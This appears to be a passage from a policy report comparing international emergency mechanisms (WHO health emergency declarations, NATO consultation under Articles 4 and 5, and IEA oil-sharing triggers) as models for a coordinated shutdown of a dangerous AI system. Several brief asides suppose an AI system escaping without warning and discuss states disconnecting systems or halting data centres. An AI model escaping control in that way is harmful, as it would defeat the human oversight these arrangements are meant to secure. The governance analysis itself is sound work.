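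WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. The longer delay came before the notice. Maffioli (2020), in *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, dates the first identification of the illness in Wuhan to 8 December, 23 days before the public heard of it. WHO could not find an unofficial report until somebody had published one.

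If the reply is incomplete, WHO can offer to help assess the outbreak, but it cannot send inspectors without the government's agreement. An international team studying the origins of COVID-19 reached Wuhan only in January 2021. The IAEA had the same difficulty getting access to the nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia.

WHO's remaining option is to tell other states what it knows. Under the 2005 text, it "may" do so when a government refuses its help and the risk is large enough. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should". Otherwise, WHO generally keeps a state's notification confidential until it declares an emergency or another exception applies. This probably makes governments more willing to report early, but it also means a neighbouring country may not hear about an outbreak that WHO already knows of.

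### Who declares the emergency

The formal alarm is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* lists the three conditions for declaring one: the event is extraordinary, it endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and it may need a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one.

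The Director-General first discusses the matter with the affected government. If they agree there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for advice on what states should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency before the Director-General decides. The government can present its case and nominate an expert to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the declaration. The nuclear notification convention, by contrast, leaves the equivalent judgement to the state where the accident happens.

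The Director-General picks the committee's members for each event from a roster of experts. A committee can meet quickly. The first held a teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it (*World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). The committee's advice is not binding. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, and six were in favour, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

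In 2026 Tedros went further and declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May, before a committee had met. No Director-General had done that before, according to WHO (2026). Both affected governments had agreed, and the committee endorsed the decision two days later. Tedros relied on a paragraph that has been in the Regulations since 2005, so earlier Directors-General could probably have saved the same few days whenever the affected government agreed.

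### How long declarations have taken

A government that used all the time available to it would have 48 hours to assess an event and 24 to notify WHO. Adding 48 hours for a disagreement with the Director-General and 48 for convening a committee, as in 2009, gives a week. Some declarations took far longer:

| Emergency | First notice | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
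| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | Late October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 94 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The starting points are not all equivalent. The 2009 figure counts from the American notification, although Mexico had reported an unexplained respiratory outbreak some days earlier. The 2026 figure counts from Uganda's first confirmed case, when the outbreak was known to have crossed a border. By then the virus had been spreading undetected in the DRC for some time. The table leaves out polio in 2014 and the second mpox declaration, in August 2024, because neither had a clear beginning. WHO declared no emergency in 2025.

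The delay in declaring an Ebola emergency in 2014 did the most damage. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, and *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* concludes that it already met the legal conditions for a declaration that month. By August it had killed nearly 1,000 people. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press show that senior WHO officials feared a declaration would anger the affected governments and harm their economies. WHO had also received heavy criticism for its first declaration, in 2009, which many people thought had caused needless alarm about a fairly mild influenza.

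The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Some later inquiries suggested that better preparation and a faster response could have prevented most of the deaths, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*. A declaration in March would have prevented only some of those deaths, because the three worst-hit countries had few laboratories, treatment beds or trained staff.

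For COVID-19, the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and again on 30 January (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). Its members were divided at the first meeting but agreed at the second. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, which would have saved about a week. Many governments then lost more time than that by doing little until 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the Regulations, unlike the emergency declaration made 41 days earlier.

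Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg studied what delayed the responses to H1N1, Ebola in 2014 and Zika. They found that slow political mobilisation accounted for almost twice as much delay as weak disease surveillance, according to York University, where Hoffman is a professor. More severe or widespread outbreaks did not bring a faster response. WHO made its fastest declaration for H1N1, the least severe of the three, when only three countries had cases. The Zika virus had reached 21 countries by the time WHO acted.

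In all three cases, WHO declared the emergency within days of the first infections among American citizens. Hoffman and Silverberg suggest that a direct effect on Americans may be a necessary condition for a global response. Three cases are too few to establish that, and the declaration of July 2019 counts against it, since no American is known to have caught Ebola in that outbreak. Their finding about politics has more support, because later delays followed the same pattern. The Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC was widely known in 2018 and 2019, yet three committee meetings ended without a declaration.

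### What a declaration changes

The main effects of a declaration are that WHO gives all states the relevant information and the Director-General issues temporary recommendations. The Regulations define these recommendations as non-binding advice, and the recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A declaration brings no sanctions and no power to close a border or an airport.

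In May 2026 WHO recommended that the DRC and Uganda isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days and screen travellers leaving the country, and that other states prepare for imported cases. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to people from the affected countries. Five days earlier, WHO had said in its initial advice that such measures came from fear and had "no basis in science". WHO argues that closing a border pushes travellers to unofficial crossings where nobody screens them, and makes it harder to bring in staff and supplies.

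Article 43 allows states to go further than WHO recommends if their measures rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than reasonable alternatives would. A state whose measure significantly interferes with international traffic must give WHO its reasons, and a country affected by the measure can request talks. Neither step obliges the state to withdraw the measure. Ignoring WHO's advice is not necessarily a breach of the Regulations, and a breach carries no penalty.

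Many states have used this freedom. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government and news websites and wrote to embassies, and obtained usable information on the responses of 187 of the 196 parties. Of these, 43 (23%) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 (8%) imposed other substantial restrictions. Nearly a third therefore went against WHO's advice. The rest may have followed it because they agreed with it, or simply because they had few visitors from West Africa.

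The same thing happened in 2026. The United States announced entry restrictions on people from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan one day after the declaration, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). South Sudan had no confirmed case at the time. Canada and Mexico followed with their own bans, according to Pulse Uganda's *List* (2026), and Uganda closed its border with the DRC. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes the restrictions to the declaration itself.

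An alarm can therefore make governments act very fast, but not necessarily as the experts want or in coordination with each other. The prospect of restrictions also delays the alarm. In June 2019, when Ebola had just crossed from the DRC into Uganda, the Emergency Committee still advised against a declaration, partly because it feared that travel and trade restrictions would hurt the response. Countries that expect to lose trade and tourism also have a reason to report late. Tedros warned in May 2026 that bans could discourage openness (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026).

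A declaration can also lead to action in the wrong places. After the mpox declaration of 2022, wealthy countries vaccinated their own people, while the DRC, where the disease was most common, had no vaccine. According to a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, described in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026), cases in the DRC were rising by 2023 and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. But few governments paid attention until WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024.

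### The 2024 amendments

On 1 June 2024, WHO's members agreed to amend the Regulations in response to COVID-19. The main novelty is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must first find that an event is an ordinary international emergency caused by a communicable disease. It must then meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
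- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to act before a pandemic has fully developed. But the new level gives WHO almost no power beyond what it has in an ordinary emergency. At both levels, WHO's recommendations are only advice, and the same new duties under the amendments apply. WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products, and states undertake to support its efforts, "subject to applicable law and available resources". Tedros considered the new level for Ebola in May 2026 and decided that it did not meet the conditions.

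The amendments took effect through deemed consent. WHO (2024) notified states of the changes in a letter of 19 September 2024. Most had ten months to reject them, and those that stayed silent became bound on 19 September 2025. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened these periods, so they had until 19 March 2026 to decide. Because of this procedure, WHO did not have to wait for well over a hundred parliaments to ratify the text, which might have taken years.

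Some states objected rather than accept the amendments by staying silent. The United States and Italy rejected them in July 2025, and Austria lodged a provisional objection because its parliament had not yet approved them. The American government argued that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over national health policy, although the text leaves decisions on lockdowns, borders and vaccination to each state.

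The United States has since left WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The older version of the Regulations may still bind the country, because a state can be a party without being a member of WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are. In any case, WHO has lost its largest funder and can no longer count on early information from American health agencies. An AI agreement could also lose a member, and losing the United States would harm it more than it harmed WHO, because so many of the computers and developers are American.

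### One alarm or several levels

Until 2025, the Director-General could only declare an emergency or not declare one. At its first COVID-19 meeting, the Emergency Committee complained that this choice was too restrictive and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) notes that Tedros, the Director-General, wanted one too.

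The main argument for several levels is that they would make it easier to warn early. If WHO can only declare a full international emergency, officials hesitate to do so on incomplete evidence, because a false alarm loses the affected country money and damages WHO's credibility. WHO's experience in 2009 appears to have made it hesitate in this way in 2014. With a lower level, WHO could tell governments to prepare without suggesting that they close their borders. After the West African epidemic, Siedner, Gostin and colleagues (2015), in *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, likewise proposed letting the Director-General distinguish more finely between epidemics.

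Opponents reply that a Director-General under pressure from an affected government could choose the intermediate level as a compromise when the facts justify the full alarm. Officials would also have to argue about a second threshold, and nervous governments might impose travel bans even at the intermediate level.

Experience with influenza supports some of these worries. In 2009 WHO had a separate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, and it declared the top phase on 11 June. The phases measured how far the virus had spread rather than how dangerous it was, so the top phase sounded far worse than the disease turned out to be. Declaring it also triggered contracts that required governments to buy large amounts of vaccine, some of which they never used. WHO replaced the scale in 2013. The episode shows that levels need to measure what people will take them to mean, but not that every graded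 system would fail.

In 2022, before negotiations on the amendments began, the United States proposed an intermediate alert, but the final text does not include one. States instead placed the new level above the existing one. This may help in a future pandemic if governments again ignore the ordinary declaration, as many did in February 2020, but it does not make it easier for a reluctant official to give the first warning.

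Africa already has a second alarm, because the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, can declare a continental emergency without waiting for WHO. It did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO acted. Regional bodies may be less hesitant because their members are closest to the danger. *From PHEIC to PHECs* also cites criticism of how WHO's committees apply their criteria.

Helen Clark, co-chair of the Independent Panel, thinks that even a prompt declaration comes too late for many people. She thinks governments should invest in local health services that can stop an outbreak where it starts. Such services could complement a lower alarm level, since a warning is of little use in a district with nobody to respond to it.

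### The effect on the five stages

The Regulations are meant to speed up detection, which the nuclear notification convention leaves to each state. They require every party to strengthen its laboratories and disease surveillance within five years, with possible extensions. By 2014, only about a third of countries had told WHO that they met the requirements. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* examined 347 outbreaks and found that they were discovered and first publicly reported faster over the period, though improvement slowed after 2010. Some of the improvement surely came from the internet and better laboratory tests rather than from the Regulations.

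Even a country that meets the requirements can miss a rare disease. Early Ebola resembles malaria, and in East Africa a patient with a fever is much more likely to have malaria. *The geography of waiting* (2026) describes how samples must reach a suitable laboratory and results must then pass through hospital, district and national offices before anyone traces contacts, and each step can add delay.

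The Regulations improve notification most. They give governments a deadline, and a government gains less by staying silent because WHO can learn about an outbreak from other sources. Verification is also faster when a government cooperates, since WHO can expect an answer to a question the next day. When a government does not cooperate, WHO can only publish the information it has.

The Regulations split the decision stage in two. One person can decide within days that there is an emergency, without a vote of the member states. Each government then decides separately how to respond, and the Regulations hardly speed up that second decision. A coordinated shutdown would depend on the second decision.

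Action depends mostly on local conditions, as the 2026 Ebola outbreak illustrates. The DRC had 51 confirmed cases three days after the declaration and 515 by 6 June, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). By 17 November the number had risen to 11,613, including 5,678 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) names worsening insecurity as the main obstacle to expanding the response. Most of the recent deaths occurred outside treatment centres, where patients can easily infect the people caring for them. Uganda had far fewer cases and a more stable government. It had found no new infections since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in late August.

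## How fast does NATO consultation lead to joint action?

The World Health Organization can raise an alarm, but each government then chooses its own response. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) instead make military decisions together through permanent institutions. The alliance has 32 members, a council that can meet within hours, a common military command and plans written in advance. Members have sent forces within days when they agreed, but disagreements have delayed action for weeks despite these institutions.

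### What Articles 4 and 5 require

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges the members to consult "whenever, in the opinion of any of them", the territory, independence or security of a member is under threat. A single government can therefore trigger consultation before any harm occurs, without having to prove the threat. Unlike the nuclear notification convention, Article 4 leaves the judgement to the governments that feel endangered, which have a strong reason to request consultation.

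Article 4 requires members only to consult. They meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, and may or may not agree on anything. DW's *What are NATO Articles 4 and 5?* (2022) notes that the article puts no direct pressure on them to act. By September 2025, members had invoked it nine times, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025). All nine came after 2002, and Turkey made five of them. The results ranged from air defence missiles for Turkey to a meeting in 2015 at which Turkey informed its allies of the measures it was taking against terrorism.

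Under Article 5, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each must assist the victim "forthwith", but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", according to the treaty text published by NATO. An ally therefore has to help, but it could decide in good faith that money, equipment or intelligence is enough. The article does not require a vote before an ally may act. In practice, governments want a joint finding that the article applies, and they have made one only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

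### The bargain of 1949

When diplomats negotiated this wording, the Brussels Treaty of March 1948 already contained a stronger promise. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had agreed that if one of them was attacked in Europe, the others would give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The European governments wanted a similar promise from the United States. A draft of December 1948 would have committed each ally to "such military or other action" as might be necessary, which made the need for action an objective question.

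The US Senate had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and many senators objected to a clause that might commit the country to war automatically. Under the American constitution, only Congress can declare war. The issue came up on the Senate floor in February 1949. The leading senators on foreign policy, the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, pressed Secretary of State Dean Acheson for looser language that would let each country judge for itself what was necessary. They also disliked the word "military". The Europeans feared that a text that didn't mention force would deter nobody.

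The final version of Article 5 included both the phrase the US senators wanted, "as it deems necessary", and the one the Europeans wanted, "including the use of armed force". Article 11 added that members would carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes. The US Senate approved the treaty in July 1949 by 82 votes to 13.

The Europeans had to accept the North Atlantic Treaty's looser clause for the United States to join, and they were probably right to do so. The Brussels Treaty imposed a stronger duty, but only on five countries that could not have stopped a Soviet invasion by themselves, and by 1951 they had handed their joint military organisation over to NATO. Even that duty was not fully automatic, since each government would still have judged what help it was able to give. The allies later made American help more likely in other ways, above all by stationing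 American troops in Europe, where an attacker could hardly avoid them. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice if a strict duty to shut down computers kept out the states that host most of them.

### Consensus and silence

NATO adopts a proposal without a vote if no member opposes it, so any government can block a decision. Every member keeps a permanent delegation at the headquarters in Brussels, so the Council can meet at very short notice. But the ambassadors need instructions from their capitals, and on a serious matter these have to come from a minister or head of government.

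NATO uses the silence procedure to avoid a meeting on every text. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, which may be days or only hours away. If no government objects by then, the proposal is adopted. If a government objects, it "breaks silence" and the talks resume. This is a form of deemed consent, like the one that brought the amended health regulations into force, but it works much faster.

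The silence procedure saves time when a government is indifferent, undecided or slow to answer. It also makes blocking politically harder, because a government with mild doubts must object in front of its allies rather than fail to reply. It does not overcome a firm objection. A very short deadline can backfire, because a government may break silence just to get more time.

### What the allies decide beforehand

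In 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported more consultation, but with limits. In a sudden emergency, he told the Council, "it was more important to take action than to discuss the emergency", according to NATO's records. The allies have since dealt with the risk of delay by holding many of the discussions in advance.

Defence plans set out which forces would go where and who would command them. In 2023 the allies approved three new regional plans, covering the north and the Atlantic, central Europe, and the south-east. The Council decides whether to activate a plan but does not have to design one during the crisis.

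NATO also keeps a catalogue of crisis response measures, smaller steps such as raising the readiness of certain units, tightening security at bases or sharing more intelligence. Officials have already written out what each measure involves and which authority can approve it, so governments can choose from a list rather than negotiate new wording. They can also start with mild measures while the facts are still unclear.

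Finally, the allies delegate some powers to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American general who commands NATO's operations. In 2015 they allowed the commander to alert, assemble and prepare the alliance's rapid reaction troops without waiting for a Council decision, but deploying them still required the Council's approval. The delegation goes further in air policing, where fighters stand ready around the clock and NATO's air operations centres can send them to meet an unidentified aircraft without consulting the allies' ambassadors.

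The allies seem most willing to delegate when the response must be very fast and is easy to undo. A commander can recall a fighter within minutes, but sending troops to a border country may provoke an irreversible reaction. National governments keep much of the control over when their pilots may open fire, which is even more sensitive. If states followed the same logic for AI, they might let officials disconnect a suspicious system from the network for a few hours, but require ministers to decide whether to shut down a whole data centre.

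### From the first danger to the first forces

| Emergency | Starting point | Joint decision | First forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States | 11 September 2001 | 4 October (23 days) | About four weeks |
| Defence of Turkey | US proposal of 15 January 2003 | 16 February (32 days) | 26 February (42 days) |
| Invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Same day | About four days |
| Drones over Poland | 10 September 2025 | 12 September (2 days) | Already in the air |
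| Jets over Estonia | 19 September 2025 | Council met on 23 September (4 days) | Already on alert |
| Missiles in Poland | 20 November 2026 | None on shooting missiles down by 2 December | Surveillance plane by 1 December |

In 2001 the Council met the day after the September 11 attacks and agreed that Article 5 would apply if they had been directed from abroad. American officials presented their evidence on 2 October, and the allies accepted it. The United States then asked for specific help, and about a day later, on 4 October, the allies agreed on eight measures, including intelligence sharing and access to airfields. *NATO Article 5* gives 4 October as the date when NATO confirmed that Article 5 applied. In the second week of October, NATO surveillance aircraft left for the United States to help patrol its skies.

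Most of this delay came from establishing who was responsible and waiting for the United States to say what it wanted. The need for consensus added little. The United States preferred to run its own war, and began bombing Afghanistan with British support on 7 October, outside NATO's command. A formal right to help can therefore matter less than whether the attacked country wants a joint operation.

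In 2003, NATO members failed to agree on whether to plan for the defence of Turkey, Iraq's neighbour. The United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, proposed the planning on 15 January. France, Germany and Belgium delayed it because they thought it would treat war as inevitable while United Nations inspectors were still at work. Secretary General George Robertson then put the proposal under the silence procedure, which meant it would pass unless a member objected by 10 February. France and Belgium objected, and Germany supported them. NATO records that Turkey invoked Article 4 on 10 February.

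Robertson got around the deadlock by moving the decision to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left the integrated military structure in 1966. This removed France's veto, but Germany and Belgium still had to drop their objections, which they did on 16 February after a long day of talks. The first surveillance aircraft reached Turkey ten days later. The same move would not work today, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and NATO abolished the committee in 2010.

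NATO moved much faster on 24 February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Eight eastern members immediately invoked Article 4, according to The Conversation's *Ukraine invasion*, and the Council met that morning. The Council activated the defence plans for the eastern part of the alliance, which gave the Supreme Allied Commander wider authority to move forces. Around 28 February, French troops from NATO's response force began arriving in Romania.

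NATO moved quickly in large part because it had warning. American intelligence had predicted the invasion for months, and NATO had already raised the readiness of some units. The decision was also easy, since the allies were reinforcing their own territory with the consent of the countries receiving the troops. Fighting for Ukraine, which was not a member, would have divided them badly. Governments would have neither advantage if an AI system escaped without warning.

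On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down while an Italian surveillance plane and a German air defence unit helped track them. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 only afterwards. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border. The first contributions included aircraft from Denmark, France and Germany.

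In Estonia, consultation came later still. Three Russian fighters spent about twelve minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September, which was too short a time for ambassadors to consult. Italian jets on air policing duty, already on alert, went up to meet them under standing orders. The Council discussed the incident four days later, when it could condemn the violation and warn Russia but could no longer affect the immediate response.

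### Missiles in Poland in 2026

Judging by Ananyeva (2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, no member had invoked Article 4 in 2026 by late November. The report dates the last invocation to autumn 2025. The allies still had incidents to discuss. A Russian missile exploded near a Polish village on 30 July. The Irish Times' *Nato says it will 'defend territory' after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk saw no reason to think Poland had been the target. The Council met on 12 August about violations of Polish and Romanian airspace and expressed its solidarity, according to NATO (2026).

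A more serious case followed on 20 November, when missiles landed in Poland. Early reports, including PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), described two missiles and a suspected drone. By 1 December, ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reported three cruise missiles. They had landed about 35 kilometres from European troops training for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. Tusk called the incident a probable provocation, and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

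Poland planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency meeting, according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper. The newspaper cites a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Secretary General's office had asked members to use the article sparingly, fearing that frequent use would make it meaningless. Both Russian outlets have an interest in showing NATO as hesitant, and the report relies on unnamed diplomats. Still, the worry is plausible. Members can call a meeting without Article 4, so invoking it serves mainly as a signal, which would weaken if members used it often.

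NATO sent a surveillance plane, and the alliance's commander began considering what else to deploy. Allies found it harder to decide whether to shoot down missiles over Ukraine before they reached Poland. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued that this would be self-defence if Ukraine asked for it. "The fact is, there is no consensus on this," Secretary General Mark Rutte told reporters on 1 December. On 2 December, Washington warned against letting the war spread while Poland pressed its case to the other foreign ministers, according to PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026). The governments still disagreed after twelve days of access to a permanent council.

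### When the threat comes from a leading member

The wording of Article 4 does not require the threat to come from outside NATO, so Denmark could have invoked it against the United States over Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Danish kingdom that President Trump wants to acquire. In January 2026 the White House refused to rule out military force. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on an ally would end NATO. Several European allies sent small military teams to Greenland at Denmark's invitation, and Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs.

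Denmark never formally requested consultation. If it had, the Council would have had to meet, and the American ambassador could have blocked any decision. The treaty contains no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The general who would carry out a NATO plan to defend Greenland is an American who also commands US forces in Europe and answers to the US president in that role.

Consultation could still have let Denmark put its case on record, learn who supported it and make the United States explain itself to thirty other governments. But it could also have deepened the quarrel, and Denmark had reason to prefer quieter talks. On 21 January, Trump ruled out force in a speech at Davos. After meeting Rutte there, he withdrew the tariff threat and announced the outline of a future deal. Rutte's mediation may have helped, but falling share prices and European threats of trade retaliation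 were also putting pressure on Trump to back down.

In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without consulting their allies. They withdrew because of American financial pressure, not because of a decision by NATO's Council. NATO's members responded by taking consultation more seriously, but did not give the Council power over members that ignore it.

NATO's reliance on consensus is a serious weakness in it as a model for a coordinated shutdown. If the dangerous system were American, NATO could question the US government and offer help, but it could not order American data centres to stop. The same would be true of Chinese data centres in any consensus body that included both countries.

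### Which stages become shorter

Detection is faster in NATO than under the nuclear or health agreements because the allies share radar, surveillance aircraft and air operations centres that watch the sky constantly. Delegations can notify each other almost immediately because they work in the same building. States could set up similar contact arrangements for AI fairly cheaply. An equivalent of the shared sensors would be much harder to create because it would mean monitoring private companies' computers.

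Permanent institutions help less with verification. In 2001 it took three weeks to present evidence that satisfied all the allies. Verification was faster after a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022. Many people at first suspected Russia, and Poland considered invoking Article 4, but by the time the Council met the next day, the evidence pointed to a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. If a rule had required immediate retaliation, NATO would have punished the wrong country. Some of the time that consultation takes is therefore worth keeping, especially if the action would be hard to reverse.

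Because NATO plans in advance, the Council can approve a prepared response instead of designing one, and in February 2022 it did so within a day. Where the allies have delegated the decision, as in air policing, it takes minutes. Neither method overcomes a determined objection, as the disputes of 2003 and 2026 show. NATO's members are also allies that have trained together for decades, while the United States and China would start with much less trust. NATO's fastest times are therefore better treated as a rough limit on how quickly an AI agreement could work than as a forecast.

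Action is quickest when the forces are already in place. Turkey asked for Patriot air defence missiles on 21 November 2012. The allies approved the request in 13 days, but the first battery took another 53 days to become operational, on 26 January 2013. Moving heavy equipment takes time, but someone at a data centre can switch off computers quickly if they have the authority to do it and have practised.

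## Which agreements make action follow from a trigger?

NATO cannot act jointly while any member objects. With an automatic trigger, by contrast, action follows unless the parties decide to stop it. States have agreed to automatic or nearly automatic triggers for sharing oil in a shortage, restoring United Nations (UN) sanctions on Iran and searching ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Members have never activated the oil-sharing system. The sanctions returned on schedule in 2025, though Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

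### Sharing oil in a shortage

When Arab producers cut oil exports in October 1973, the industrial countries failed to respond together. A joint response through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which they belonged, would have needed unanimity. In November 1974, sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, the founders wanted a technical finding, rather than a political decision, to trigger the emergency measures.

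The founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018) in its amended version, sets three triggers, all measured against oil consumption over four recent quarters:

- If the members as a group lose at least 7%, each must cut its consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil.
- If the group loses at least 12%, each must cut by 10%, and they share the oil in the same way.
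- If a single member loses more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest.

Each applies as soon as members can "reasonably be expected" to suffer such a loss, so these are pre-harm triggers.

The treaty also contains the formula for sharing oil. Suppose a country normally uses 1,000,000 barrels a day. After the compulsory 7% cut, it may use 930,000. It must take part of that from its own emergency reserves, say 30,000, which leaves it with a right to 900,000 barrels from production and imports. If it has only 850,000, the others owe it 50,000. If it has 960,000, it must give up 60,000. The formula assumes that every country has made its cuts and kept its reserves, so a country that has neglected either gains no extra oil, which matters because the treaty has no formal penalties.

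The procedure runs as follows:

1. The IEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, finds that a supply loss has reached a trigger or soon will, and informs the governments.
2. A committee of government representatives meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48.
3. The Governing Board, where all members sit, meets within 48 hours of the report. It then has 48 hours to stop the measures, limit them or change their timing.
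4. If it does none of these, members must carry out the measures within 15 days.

These limits add up to 23 days, but the IEA's history gives 24 days as the worst case. If all members agreed, they could start on the first day.

Stopping the measures is deliberately hard. Under the 2018 voting table, 29 countries had three general votes each, plus further votes based on how much oil they used. Stopping sharing across the group took 66 general votes, which means at least 22 countries, and 60% of all votes combined. Eight countries could therefore keep the measures in force. Stopping help for a single member took 26 countries, so the member in trouble needed only three allies to keep it. An ordinary majority could later reverse a Board decision to stop the measures.

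Applying the 7% trigger takes some judgment. The Secretariat has to use figures from governments and oil companies to estimate how much oil would have arrived without the disruption and how much will arrive now. It also has to consider the cause of the disruption. In 1980 the IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, told governments that embargoes, wars and major natural disasters should activate the system, while strikes, ordinary market movements and brief interruptions should not.

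### Why the oil trigger has never led to sharing

The system came closest to use in 1979, after the Iranian revolution had almost halted Iran's oil exports. The group's loss stayed well below 7%, but Sweden's exceeded 7%, and in May Sweden asked the IEA to activate the trigger for a single member. The Governing Board found too little support and referred the case back to the Secretariat for study. The Secretariat attributed the shortage partly to a hard winter, Swedish price controls and reduced Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies offered to consider helping, and the shortage eased.

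Sweden's request shows a gap in the automatic procedure, which depends on the Secretariat making a finding. Once it has made one, governments can stop the measures only by a vote that is hard to win. If it makes none within 72 hours of a member's request, that member can take the case to the governments, but a majority then has to vote for activation. Whoever makes the finding therefore has more influence than is apparent from the voting rules.

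The crisis of 1979 to 1981 also showed that the trigger measured the wrong thing. Frightened buyers bid up oil prices, which doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel in late 1980. This caused severe economic damage, although the group never came close to losing 7% of its supply. The treaty did not provide for this situation, so in March 1979 governments could only set a political goal of reducing demand by two million barrels a day, about 5% of their consumption. They did not divide the goal among countries, so nobody was clearly responsible for meeting it.

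In 1984 members adopted a more flexible procedure for releasing emergency stocks together and for taking other measures such as cutting consumption. A stock release adds oil to the market, while sharing only moves existing oil between countries. A release can also calm buyers as soon as governments announce it, and it costs little during the crisis because governments have already paid for the stocks. Sharing would require officials and companies to redirect cargoes month by month and argue about the price. By the 1990s, a much larger and faster oil market was already moving supplies to whoever would pay.

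The 1984 procedure is more flexible than the treaty's, but it does not start automatically. The IEA's history acknowledges that it requires a political decision and lacks the treaty's "fail-safe" feature. In 1995 governments agreed that even after a loss of more than 7%, they would normally consider stock releases and similar measures before sharing oil. The treaty's trigger remains in force, but only as a last resort.

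In the first release, in 1991, governments approved the plan in advance and let one official decide when to activate it. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the UN embargo that followed had removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market, but other producers made up most of the loss. On 11 January 1991, with war approaching, IEA governments approved a plan that fixed each country's contribution. The air campaign began on 17 January, and the executive director, Helga Steeg, activated the plan the same day. The plan was to make 2.5 million barrels a day available within 15 days, four-fifths of it from stocks.

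Even collecting data required legal preparation. In 1990, American oil companies could not hand over confidential figures without protection from competition law. Congress had already created a procedure for granting that protection, but approval still took eight days.

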